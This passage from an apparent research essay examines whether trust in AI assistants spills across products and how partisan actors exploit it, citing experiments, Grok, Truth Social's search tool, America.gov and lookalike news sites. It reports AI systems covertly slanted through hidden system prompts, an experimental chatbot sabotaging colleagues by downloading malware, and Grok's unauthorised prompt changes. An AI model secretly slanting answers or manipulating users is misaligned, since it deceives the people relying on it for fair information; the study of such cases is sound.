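Users of the covert version found the chatbot slightly more biased than users of the unmodified one did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they reported trusting it as much. The experiment covered one issue on which few Americans have firm views, and the participants knew they were in a study. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, but note that a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive or feed it biased sources.

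### Could assistants restore agreement on facts?

Writers including the philosopher Dan Williams and the journalist Dylan Matthews have argued that AI assistants could help restore agreement on facts. People who follow different media often start an argument from different facts. If they ask the same few assistants, get the same well-supported answers and accept them as fair, their beliefs should move closer together. Unlike a newspaper's fact-check, an assistant can also answer each person's particular objections, and it can do this for millions of people at little cost.

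Some of the evidence is encouraging. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's blank-screen group, ChatGPT persuaded supporters of both parties. In Goel's experiment, it reduced confidence in all the false beliefs associated with Democrats and most of those associated with Republicans. The exceptions were the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, two of the subjects where agreement would matter most. Agreement on facts might also leave much of politics unchanged. Goel points out that evidence can directly address the belief that immigrants commit more crimes than citizens, but not the view that there is too much immigration, which may rest on ideas of fairness or national identity.

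The usual reply is that the same persuasive power can spread falsehoods just as well. Goel argues that if the content of the messages persuades people, almost anyone can spread false claims this way at very low cost, but if the AI's reputation persuades them, the effect will last only as long as the reputation. Most of the evidence favours the first possibility. Tormala makes a similar point about openness to AI, telling Stanford that the team's research is "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate". DiGiuseppe and Robison cite experiments in which language models talked people into believing conspiracy theories. Their own results show that a model can persuade without inventing evidence, which is good news for honest developers, but they don't show that a dishonest model would be less persuasive.

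Whether assistants bring people together therefore depends on which ones people use and who controls them. Agreement requires a few accurate assistants that both sides accept. It would be less likely if each party's supporters used their own fact-checking chatbot, or accepted corrections from assistants such as Grok and Perplexity only when these suited their side. People also have to ask assistants about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and just under 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Those who do ask are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are the hardest to change.

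If an assistant succeeded in correcting a false belief, any party that benefits from the belief would also have a strong reason to attack the assistant. If the attack worked as well as the heavy warning did, it would reduce the correction's effect by more than a quarter among the party's own supporters, who are the people most likely to hold the belief.

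## Whether one assistant's conduct changes trust in the others

A politician who convinces supporters that ChatGPT is biased may also make them wary of Claude and Gemini, or may lead them to switch to one of those instead. Premise 3, that people trust assistants partly as a group, requires some of what people think of one assistant to carry over to the others. Psychologists call this spillover and have found it repeatedly in experiments on AI errors and misconduct. There is much less evidence about politics, and some of it suggests that people can judge well-known brands separately.

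### Why people might judge assistants as a group

If assistants resemble one another, what one of them does is evidence about the rest. Suppose a user thinks there is a 40% chance that all assistants are alike, so that either every one is fair or every one is slanted, and a 60% chance that each is fair or slanted independently of the others. Before seeing how any of them behaves, the user gives each a 70% chance of being fair. If one turns out to be slanted, the chance that the next is fair drops to 42%. If it turns out to be fair, the chance for the next rises to 82%. A user who thinks assistants may be alike will therefore trust the others less after a scandal at one, but will also trust an unknown app more if ChatGPT has a good reputation.

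Some generalising is justified, since Republican raters saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies that researchers tested in 2025. But people may generalise too much, because they tend to see the members of a group they don't belong to (an out-group) as more alike than the members of their own. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Transference* that people treat AI systems as an out-group. When they asked 300 online respondents how far various algorithms and human officials belonged to the same group as the respondent, the algorithms averaged 1.86 on a seven-point scale and the humans 5.34. This result is unsurprising, and the more important question is whether people also think that algorithms are all alike and generalise as a result.

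### Failures that spread from one algorithm to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested this in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about algorithms that American states use to run public services. In one, participants read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The researchers call this difference "algorithmic transference". They found a similar gap in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in computing.

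Every group in these comparisons read about a failure. Participants may have already thought that algorithms were worse than people at allocating benefits, and the news about Arkansas may not have changed their views. The next two experiments make that explanation less likely. To give participants the same starting point, both told everyone that between 35% and 40% of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate, and the gap remained.

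Participants in one of these experiments also rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing such work across the country were to one another. Participants rated the algorithms as more alike (5.60 against 4.46), and this statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. But the researchers measured perceived similarity and did not manipulate it, so something else could have driven both the similarity ratings and the expectations of failure. Participants who scored well on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI generalised as much as those who scored badly.

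In the other experiment, some participants read that states rely on different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Their rating of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer significantly different from the rating of a second person. Learning that algorithms differ should not have helped if participants had simply disliked algorithms.

| What participants read about | Expected failure of another algorithm (1–7) | Expected failure of another person (1–7) |
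|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security benefits, representative sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Benefit fraud checks, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, with a note that the systems differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |

A developer could try the same remedy by telling the public that different companies train different assistants, but it would probably work less well. The note in the experiment said that the algorithms would be hard to put in one group. A developer could not honestly say that about assistants, because many products share a base model.

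Human oversight also removed the gap. When participants read that a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help, they rated the chance of error at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm alone and 4.60 for a person alone. This is weaker evidence about spillover than it seems, because a person checking the algorithm should catch mistakes whether or not an earlier algorithm failed. Such oversight is also hard to copy, because nobody at OpenAI can read each answer before the user does.

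People least comfortable with new technology generalised most. Among participants who scored below about 3.2 on a five-point scale of discomfort, Longoni and colleagues found no significant difference between how much they generalised from algorithms and from people. That may be good news for developers, because much of the trust in assistants comes from frequent users, who presumably feel at ease with them.

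### Spillover from a named assistant

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, included the comparison that the benefits studies lacked. In their first experiment, 720 participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and the day went normally. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to do immoral things, such as breaking the law against orders, and how likely chatbots or human assistants in general were to do them.

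The misconduct raised the rating for chatbots in general from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7. It raised the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. So people generalised about human assistants too, which is some evidence against the idea that they generalise mainly about machines.

In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the researchers named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs or all humans. Higher ratings were worse. When Ezal was a human, misconduct barely changed the rating of humanity (4.05 to 4.15). When Ezal was an AI, misconduct raised the rating of AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61. Ezal's own rating rose by 2.79 points, so the rating of AIs in general worsened by about 40% as much. An effect of that size would be more than enough for premise 3.

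Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. An assistant's reputation could suffer similar damage and still be better than a politician's. The 40% may also be too high for real life, since participants rated Ezal and all AIs in one sitting, soon after reading the story. Participants had never used Ezal, had no opinion of its maker and knew of no rival to compare it with, so the experiment can't show what happens when a familiar brand misbehaves.

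More recent work also finds that AI failures spread, but gives a different reason. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised more from AI errors than from human errors, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. If so, telling people that assistants come from different companies might not be enough, and developers would also have to convince them that an assistant can be corrected. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied whether watching one algorithm perform badly puts people off unrelated ones. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), it does.

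Biswas and colleagues studied how trust in a single AI carries over from one task to another. They had 240 people use one simulated system to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about images, with a different accuracy on each task. Someone who ended one task with 10 points more confidence in the system started the next with 3 to 4 points more. People also revised their opinions only about half as fast as the evidence warranted. If politics works the same way, users will give an assistant that is good at grammar some undeserved trust when the subject changes to tax, and will be slow to correct it.

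### Why slant may spread differently

Longoni and colleagues studied mistakes, and Manoli and colleagues studied sabotage. Neither group studied political slant, and both used short invented or adapted stories instead of real assistants. In the benefits stories, the algorithm had clearly got the sum wrong. Longoni and colleagues say they don't know what happens when it is unclear whether a decision was a mistake, as is usual when two parties argue about an assistant's answer on abortion. Supporters of the party the answer favours may see no mistake to generalise from.

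Slant also benefits someone, so people may blame whoever arranged it. In another study, Longoni and colleagues told 299 people about faulty benefit calculations by an algorithm, a person or a brand, then asked them to rate their expectation that another of the same kind would fail. The rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Participants thought that people had made the brand's decisions. This suggests that distrust spreads less when the public sees human choices behind a scandal, such as a campaign group's secret instruction. But the study didn't vary whom participants blamed within one type of scandal, so it can't establish that seeing human choices caused the difference.

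Earlier research on brands found that a scandal spreads to competitors when the company involved is typical of its industry. Bad news about Burger King's meat, for example, made people think less of Wendy's. ChatGPT is a very typical assistant, so a scandal involving it could reduce trust in all assistants, while one involving an obscure party app might be seen as an exception.

The closest evidence on politics is a study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, in which a warning about ChatGPT's bias also slightly lowered trust in chatbots generally. The study tested an accusation against the best-known product, the case in which a spillover should be easiest to find.

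### Grok and Perplexity

On the social network X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity under a post and ask whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers all 1,671,841 such requests made in English between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. A surplus of Republicans on X could explain the Grok result but not the Perplexity result.

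Choosing an assistant is different from trusting it, and many of these choices were casual. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 76.8% of the users in a sample of 169,137 posts tagging Grok in spring 2025 had tagged it only once. Some may have tagged Grok to annoy an opponent or because they had just seen someone else do it.

The stronger evidence is an experiment in which Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But participants' responses split by party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, and not when they knew it came from Perplexity. So people distinguished between the two assistants. Perplexity did not share Grok's partisan reputation, although both answer the same kind of question on the same website.

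Users also have some reason to tell the two apart. On posts that both checked, their verdicts agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other false. Yet both were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Grok's partisan reputation may therefore come more from its owner, Elon Musk, and its marketing than from its verdicts.

This is good evidence that brands can have separate reputations, but it doesn't rule out a spillover. Perplexity's fact-checks might have been even more persuasive if Grok had never existed. To find out, the researchers would have needed to change one group's opinion of Grok and then compare that group's response to Perplexity with everyone else's.

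People also choose assistants along party lines when the brands are new. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built a left-wing and a right-wing fact-checking bot on the same base model, GPT 5.1, by giving them different instructions and news outlets to search. When 293 Americans could choose between the bots after seeing a few of the outlets, 88.8% of liberals took the left-wing bot and 64.2% of conservatives took the right-wing one. A few familiar names, such as Fox News and The Guardian, were enough to give each bot a political identity even though both used the same base model.

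### When users leave one assistant for another

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for a classified Pentagon network, shortly after Anthropic refused a similar arrangement. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day, according to Sensor Tower figures in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Downloads of Claude rose 51% the same day, and IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reports that it soon topped the American App Store for the first time.

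If people had blamed AI in general, Claude should have suffered too. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* says that the boycott's organisers recommended Gemini and Claude as replacements, rather than asking people to give up assistants. Claude gained from ChatGPT's trouble, and if that outcome were typical, it would refute premise 3.

This episode probably isn't typical. Anthropic had publicly taken the opposite position on the same contract a day earlier, a clear contrast that few scandals offer, and Claude's downloads had already risen by 37% before OpenAI announced its deal. Users were also objecting to what OpenAI had agreed to do for the military, which had no bearing on how fairly ChatGPT answers questions. Download figures are also a poor guide to trust. They count people who switched, but someone who deleted ChatGPT and decided to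 avoid all chatbots would appear only in the uninstall figures.

### An app that nobody has heard of

People seem to judge an assistant separately from others when they know it by name, associate it with an owner or a political party, and can see a rival that behaves differently, as is the case with Grok and ChatGPT. One assistant's conduct is more likely to affect trust in the others when people know only that they are dealing with an AI, as the participants who read about Ezal did.

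A voter app from an unfamiliar group is comparable to Ezal, especially if the deployer hides the name of the base model. Unless the group's name or sources offer a clue, users can judge the app by little except their opinion of AI assistants in general. The app can therefore probably benefit from the reputation AI assistants share, though no experiment has tested this directly.

Damage to other assistants is less certain, because by then people know more. The user who thought there was a 40% chance that all assistants are alike would lower their estimated chance of another one being fair from 70% to 42% if they heard only that "an AI chatbot" had misled voters. But if the news report explains that the campaign wrote a secret instruction, the cause is specific to that app, and the user might hardly change their estimate for other assistants. The group would then have benefited from the shared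 reputation without harming it much. So people could share out credit as premise 3 requires without causing most of the damage that premise 5 predicts.

There are two reasons to expect a worse result. First, *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand* (De Freitas, 2025) lists, among consumers' reactions to AI failures, a tendency to blame the AI first, so many people may never consider the campaign's role. Second, the explanation itself could be alarming. Someone who learns that a hidden paragraph of text can turn a neutral assistant into a partisan one may reasonably wonder what the other assistants' hidden paragraphs contain.

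### An experiment that would settle it

He and colleagues came closest to testing whether one bot's slant changes trust in another. In addition to the people who chose a bot, they had 412 use both, and the order made no difference. But both bots were slanted, so the result can't show how a slanted bot affects trust in a fair one. The researchers also listed each bot's outlets in advance and marked its sources in red or blue. Most participants noticed the slant, so the study couldn't test the effect of exposing a hidden one.

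A better test would give everyone a new assistant with an invented name, built on a well-known base model and covertly slanted. After people had used it for a while, the researchers would divide them at random into six groups:

- One group learns nothing about the assistant.
- One learns that it made factual mistakes.
- One learns that someone had secretly set it up to favour a party.
- One learns this and also which campaign wrote the instructions.
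- One learns about the slant and which base model the assistant runs on.
- One reads instead about a human fact-checking service that secretly favoured a party.

The slant would favour the participant's own party for half of each group and the opposing party for the other half. Everyone would then see the same balanced answers under the names of ChatGPT, Claude, an unknown assistant and a newspaper, and rate how fair they were. The researchers would also record whether the answers changed anyone's mind, and collect the ratings again a month later.

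Premise 3 would gain strong support if people who learned about the slant trusted the other assistants less than people who learned nothing did, and if trust in the newspaper fell less or not at all. If trust in the newspaper fell equally, that would point to general cynicism. If naming the campaign protected the other assistants, the damage from a real scandal would depend on how journalists reported it. If naming the base model shifted the blame to its developer, developers would have a strong reason to watch what deployers do with their models.

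The groups would have to be large. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning lowered general trust by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and an experiment needs almost 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Six groups would require about 9,400 people. He and colleagues paid each participant $4 for a 20-minute session and spent about 48 cents per participant on web searches. At those rates, one session for everyone would cost about $42,000.

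## How partisan actors can use the trust placed in assistants

Nobody has run that experiment, but a president's media company and a government have already built chatbots with other companies' AI. These chatbots, and some cases that involve no partisan product, help test two premises. Premise 4 is that partisan actors can use people's trust in assistants without earning it. Premise 5 is that this use can deplete the trust for everyone, while the partisan actor bears only part of the loss. The cases support premise 4 fairly well. On premise 5, they show how a partisan actor can avoid the loss, but not whether trust in assistants falls.

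### When a partisan assistant exploits anyone

An openly conservative chatbot can be as honest as an openly conservative newspaper. It exploits people's trust only if they misunderstand something about it. One test is whether users give its answers more weight than they would if they knew what the deployer knows. The campaign group's voter app is exploitative by this test, because its users would trust it less if they could read its system prompt. The experiments on warnings suggest how much less. Telling people that ChatGPT favoured their opponents made it about a quarter less persuasive, and telling them that a chatbot might try to manipulate them made it about half as persuasive.

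To apply the test, it helps to ask whether the deployer declares its side and whether the product relies on people's trust in neutral assistants. A deployer that declares its side can still rely on that trust by promising impartial facts. A deployer can also hide its side without relying on trust in assistants. For example, a campaign bot that posed as a human volunteer would abuse people's trust in other people.

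| Case | Declares its side? | Borrows a neutral assistant's standing? | What users may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab's Arya | Yes | Very little | Little of importance |
| Text bots that speak for a candidate | Yes | No | What the campaign does with their replies |
| Truth Social's Truth Search AI | Partly | Yes | Which outlets it searches |
| The US government's America.gov | No | Yes | Why it stopped answering some questions |
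| Partisan sites that neutral assistants cite | No | Yes | Who runs the site |
| xAI's Grok | Partly | Yes, when people use it to check facts | When the company changes its answers, and why |

### Chatbots that declare their side

Gab advertises Arya as conservative, and it was the most conservative of the seven chatbots that Brookings quizzed. When asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. Anyone who opens Arya expecting a conservative chatbot gets roughly that, so it exploits hardly anyone's trust. If anything, its conservative customers have more reason to complain, because Arya answered the same question inconsistently 42.5% of the time, and in the Washington Post's later test, half of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

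Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, describes campaign bots that imitate candidates and exchange personalised text messages with thousands of voters at once, while collecting data on what each voter wants. These bots raise questions about privacy and about whether voters realise they are talking to a machine. But a voter who gets a message written as if from a candidate expects it to favour that candidate, so the campaign gains nothing from assistants' reputation for neutrality.

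### Whether people discount a slant they can see

An openly partisan bot could still benefit from assistants' reputation for evenhandedness if people knew its politics but believed it anyway because it was a machine. The best evidence comes from two studies by He and colleagues, who built a left-wing and a right-wing fact-checking bot. In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. Four headlines were true, and four favoured each party. Participants then questioned one bot about four of the headlines and the other bot about the rest, and rated each headline again. In the second study, 293 people each chose one bot and used it for all eight headlines.

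Nobody told participants that a bot was liberal or conservative, but the coloured source badges and the lists of outlets, with Mother Jones for one bot and Breitbart for the other, gave them clues. Most people placed the bots on the correct side, but many saw only a weak slant. In random pairs of ratings, one for a bot from the participant's own side and one for a bot from the other side, the opposing bot was rated further from the participant's politics only 29 percentage points more often than the reverse.

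After using the bots, participants generally moved toward the bots' verdicts, whether these were right or wrong.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

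When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust too, though not all of these changes were statistically significant. An assistant may therefore be able to lower trust in a true story without saying anything false about it.

Wrong verdicts were uncommon in the experiment, partly because the researchers told both bots to cite a fact-checking source, such as Snopes, where possible. The left-wing bot judged about nine in ten headlines correctly, and the right-wing bot between 80% and 91%, depending on the study and the type of headline. So most people who accepted a verdict from the other side's bot were right to accept it, but that might not be true if a deployer cared less about accuracy.

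The bot's perceived politics made no difference for false headlines. For true headlines in the first study, it mattered mainly when the headline was unwelcome. The researchers' statistical model estimates that each extra point of perceived political distance between a participant and the bot changed the gain in trust by

0.099 − 0.051d

where d is the political distance between the participant and the headline, and all distances are on seven-point scales. When the headline is two points away, the result is almost zero. When the headline is four points away, it is about −0.1, so a bot that seemed four points more distant would add about 0.4 points less trust. That is a large reduction, since a correct verdict of "true" added 0.93 points on average. People do seem to discount a partisan bot somewhat when it confirms bad news for their side, which is where they most need a referee.

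Premise 4 would be false if people quickly recognised partisan assistants and discounted what they said. In this experiment, most people recognised the slant, but few discounted the verdicts much. He and colleagues suggest that people see AI as objective, which would mean that a partisan bot still benefits from some of the trust people place in machines. But the evidence in the answers may have persuaded people regardless of who supplied it, in which case the bots did not benefit from that trust. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed a neutral bot and a partisan human fact-checker. They also had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a bot, but rating them twice is unlikely to explain the results by itself, because trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the other.

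In the second study, 75.4% of political moderates chose the left-wing bot. They may have disliked Breitbart, or they may have regarded the left-wing bot's outlets, which included The Guardian and MSNBC, as ordinary news. If they regarded those outlets as ordinary news, moderates can mistake a partisan product for a neutral one even when they see its list of sources.

### Truth Social's search tool

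The politics of Truth Search AI were easy to guess, because it appeared on Truth Social, President Trump's social network. Trump Media, which owns the network, released a test version on 6 August 2025, using technology from Perplexity. In its announcement, Trump Media (2025) quoted a Perplexity executive who promised "direct, reliable answers with transparent citations", and its own chief executive, who said the tool would help make Truth Social more vital to the "Patriot Economy". A month earlier, Trump Media had said AI would help make the network a one-stop shop for "reliable information" and "non-woke news". The launch announcement did not mention any limit on the outlets the tool could search.

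Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* compares how Truth Social's new search tool and the free public version of Perplexity answered seven questions from journalists. Six were about politics, including the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop, and one was whether the new "Naked Gun" film was good. On Truth Social, Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, for all seven answers. The other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public version cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others. The two versions had no sources in common, but most of their answers were similar.

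Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social was one of tens of thousands of customers who build their own tools with its technology, and that any limit on sources would be entirely Truth Social's responsibility. Harwell (2025), in *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him*, reports that a Perplexity spokesman first said Truth Social had limited the sources, calling this "their choice for their audience". The spokesman later said that it probably had, but that he couldn't confirm this because Perplexity doesn't see or control how customers set up their tools.

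Premise 4 could also fail if AI companies reliably kept partisan products off their systems, but this case suggests they may not. Perplexity took part in the launch and let Trump Media quote its executive promising reliable answers, but it says it could not see how Trump Media had set up the tool. A customer less visible than the president's company could presumably have attracted even less attention.

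The answers must have disappointed anyone who wanted the tool to side with Trump. Harwell reports that it called tariffs a tax on Americans, said that the 2020 election wasn't stolen, and denied Trump's claim that crime in Washington was out of control. Android Authority's *I pit Truth Social's Perplexity-powered Truth AI against Perplexity Pro* (2025) found that the tool's sources on political questions were always conservative but saw no significant bias in its answers. Brookings found that the tool scored left of centre on both of its political quizzes. Harwell's article was first published in the Washington Post. Trump Media was suing the Post and Axios for defamation at the time, but both outlets' findings match those of Android Authority and Brookings.

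Restricting the sources may have had so little effect because conservative outlets also report polls, court rulings and crime statistics. When Harwell's newspaper asked for the best president, the tool answered that Barack Obama had the highest favourability of any living president and cited Fox News. The model had also learned from a far wider range of text than these few outlets. Brookings found that many of the articles the tool cited had little to do with the question. An answer about public broadcasting, for example, cited an article about the Chinese Communist Party. This suggests that the sources often had little influence on the answers.

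Truth Search AI therefore used Perplexity's reputation but mostly gave Perplexity's usual answers. Its users might have trusted it less if they had known about the restricted sources, but they lost little by not knowing. The restriction could matter more on questions where the facts are less clear or where outlets differ mainly in which stories they cover. None of the tests included many such questions.

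Trump Media kept the tool after its awkward start, and in September 2025 enabled it to remember earlier parts of a conversation. Around November, the tool told The Bulwark that Trump had not ended any wars since taking office and that grocery prices had risen, according to The New Republic's *Trump’s Truth Social AI Chatbot Is Hilariously Backfiring*. A summary of the company's 2025 results, *Trump Media’s $3.1B Bitcoin Treasury Overshadows $3.7M Revenue and $712M Loss*, still lists the tool among the new lines of business.

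Its audience is probably small. Truth Social received 22.5 million visits in March 2026, according to figures in the Columbia Journalism Review, while X received 4.4 billion, about 200 times as many. Associated Press' *As Trump Media scraps some businesses, it's doubling down on Truth Social* (2026) reports that in August the company said it would undo much of its expansion into other industries and concentrate on the social network. The company's new product is a paid service that gives trading firms fast access to Trump's posts.

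### A government chatbot that stopped answering

A government website can seem more neutral than a president's social network, because people also use it to look up taxes and passports. On 29 September 2026, Trump unveiled America.gov, a chatbot that bases its answers on official sources. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the head of the project said Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok helped in its development. Trump said that anyone who had used Grok, Gemini or ChatGPT would immediately understand how to use it. Those users would probably also extend their trust in those assistants to America.gov.

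The US government's new AI chatbot at first contradicted Trump's claim to have won the 2020 election. The White House told a CNN fact-checker that the chatbot would be "updated", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot then stopped commenting on past elections but continued to debunk some of Trump's other claims. Legum calls the change censorship.

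Nobody outside the government has shown who made the change or why. A government service has a good reason to stay out of party politics, and a refusal to discuss past elections applies to every party. But the refusal helps the side that disputes a settled result, because the chatbot no longer corrects the false claim. A rule against political commentary would also have stopped the chatbot from debunking Trump's other claims. Someone who first used it in October would see only a polite refusal, with no sign that it had previously answered. If officials removed the answer because it embarrassed the president, they exploited the public's trust in the chatbot.

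### Partisan sites in neutral assistants' answers

Partisans can reach the users of a neutral assistant by publishing articles that the assistant finds when it searches the web. In September 2026, the news-rating company NewsGuard published an audit of whether seven chatbots cited partisan websites that resemble local newspapers when answering questions about elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

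ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 54.2%, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 41.7%, Meta AI in 37.5% and Grok in 29.2%. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers from each chatbot, in which case Claude and Copilot would differ by one answer, and ChatGPT and Grok by ten. In 13 of all the answers (7.7%), a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

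The audit doesn't show how often ordinary election questions lead to such sites, because NewsGuard used prompts that involved twelve of them, six on each side. NewsGuard measured what chatbots cited, not whether anyone believed the answers or voted differently. It also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that rates the sources chatbots cite.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. An assistant that treated every website alike would therefore cite the more prolific side more often, even if it favored neither.

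A month later, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on a similar test by the American broadcaster NPR. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) gives the details. NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives, and 19 of its answers, about half, cited a network of sites that promoted Democrats. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. That site described itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann.

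ChatGPT's statement about McCann's plan may well have been true, since a candidate with a website devoted to his policies will probably have more published detail than his opponents. But a user would probably assume that the ranking came from an impartial comparison and that a local newspaper supported it. Many habitual users judge an answer by the outlets it cites and rarely open the links, and Americans rated local news above other sources for treating all sides fairly. So the Beacon could benefit from the reputations of both local newspapers and ChatGPT.

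This is the clearest exploitation among the real cases. The sites look like independent newspapers, and users would give their stories less weight if they knew what the operators know. Assistants can avoid it to some extent, since Huo reports that Google's products did not promote the network. But Gemini did cite partisan sites in NewsGuard's audit, so avoiding one network doesn't mean avoiding them all.

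### When a developer changes its own assistant

A developer that wants a partisan assistant can use its own rather than someone else's. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. Its developer, xAI, said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt.

The company's owner, Elon Musk, made a later change openly. In July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. Brookings reports that a new version appeared the next day and answered the same question with "sub-replacement fertility rates". The New York Times compared the May and July versions on a set of political questions and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly those on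 government and the economy.

That month, Grok also began posting Nazi messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to Harwell, the company blamed a code update that included an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and said the update had inadvertently made Grok too prone to repeating extremist views.

The overall shift was less consistent. Brookings found that Grok had moved clearly to the right on one quiz, but the other still classed it as an "establishment liberal". The Washington Post's results for Grok in June 2026 were also mixed.

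Whether this is exploitation depends on what the user knows. Musk has been open about wanting Grok to be less "woke", and someone who follows him on X could have watched him promise to change an answer. But someone who tags Grok under a post to settle an argument wants a neutral judgment, and may not know that its owner has intervened on the subject. Users do seem to know something about Grok's politics, since their responses to its fact-checks split by party. That split limits how much Grok can gain from a reputation for neutrality, and it means that part of the damage from Grok's partisan image falls on Grok itself.

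### Who bears the cost

The operators of the lookalike news sites may face no consequences. NPR could not find out who ran the network, and several groups it contacted denied involvement or did not reply. The headline in Bot Mutiny named ChatGPT, so any loss of trust was more likely to affect OpenAI's product than the people behind the sites.

In the earlier example of ten deployers, where one gained 3 from slant and the group lost 10, a chance of just over 22% of being identified was enough to deter that deployer. A website operator has no assistant of its own, so it bears none of the loss unless someone identifies it. Even if being identified made it bear the whole loss, the chance would have to be above 30% to deter it. But the operator could close the site after the election and lose little more than a web address.

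Critics of Truth Search AI and America.gov mostly blamed the deployers. Journalists ridiculed Trump Media for releasing a chatbot that contradicted Trump, and blamed the administration when America.gov stopped answering. Because the deployers were known, readers had little reason to blame assistants in general. With a covert campaign app, readers would not know who was responsible, at least until a journalist found out who had built it.

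None of these cases shows that trust in other assistants fell. The study by He and colleagues measured trust in headlines, NewsGuard and NPR counted citations, and Brookings tested the chatbots rather than the public. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that an accusation against ChatGPT slightly lowered trust in chatbots generally, but their participants had just read the accusation, whereas millions of ChatGPT users have never heard of the Kalamazoo Beacon. So the evidence that slanted products can influence people is much stronger than the evidence that they harm other assistants' reputations.

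Grok's behaviour in July 2025 would have been a good opportunity to test for such harm, because it was sudden, widely reported and clearly one company's fault. Researchers could have compared how fair people thought ChatGPT and Claude were just before and just after it. A regular survey could measure the effect of the next such episode. If the Media Insight Project asked a new sample of about 1,100 adults every month which source treats all sides most fairly, it could probably detect a fall in the chatbots' share from 11% to 8%, but not one from 11% to 10%.

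## How news agencies built and risked a reputation for neutrality

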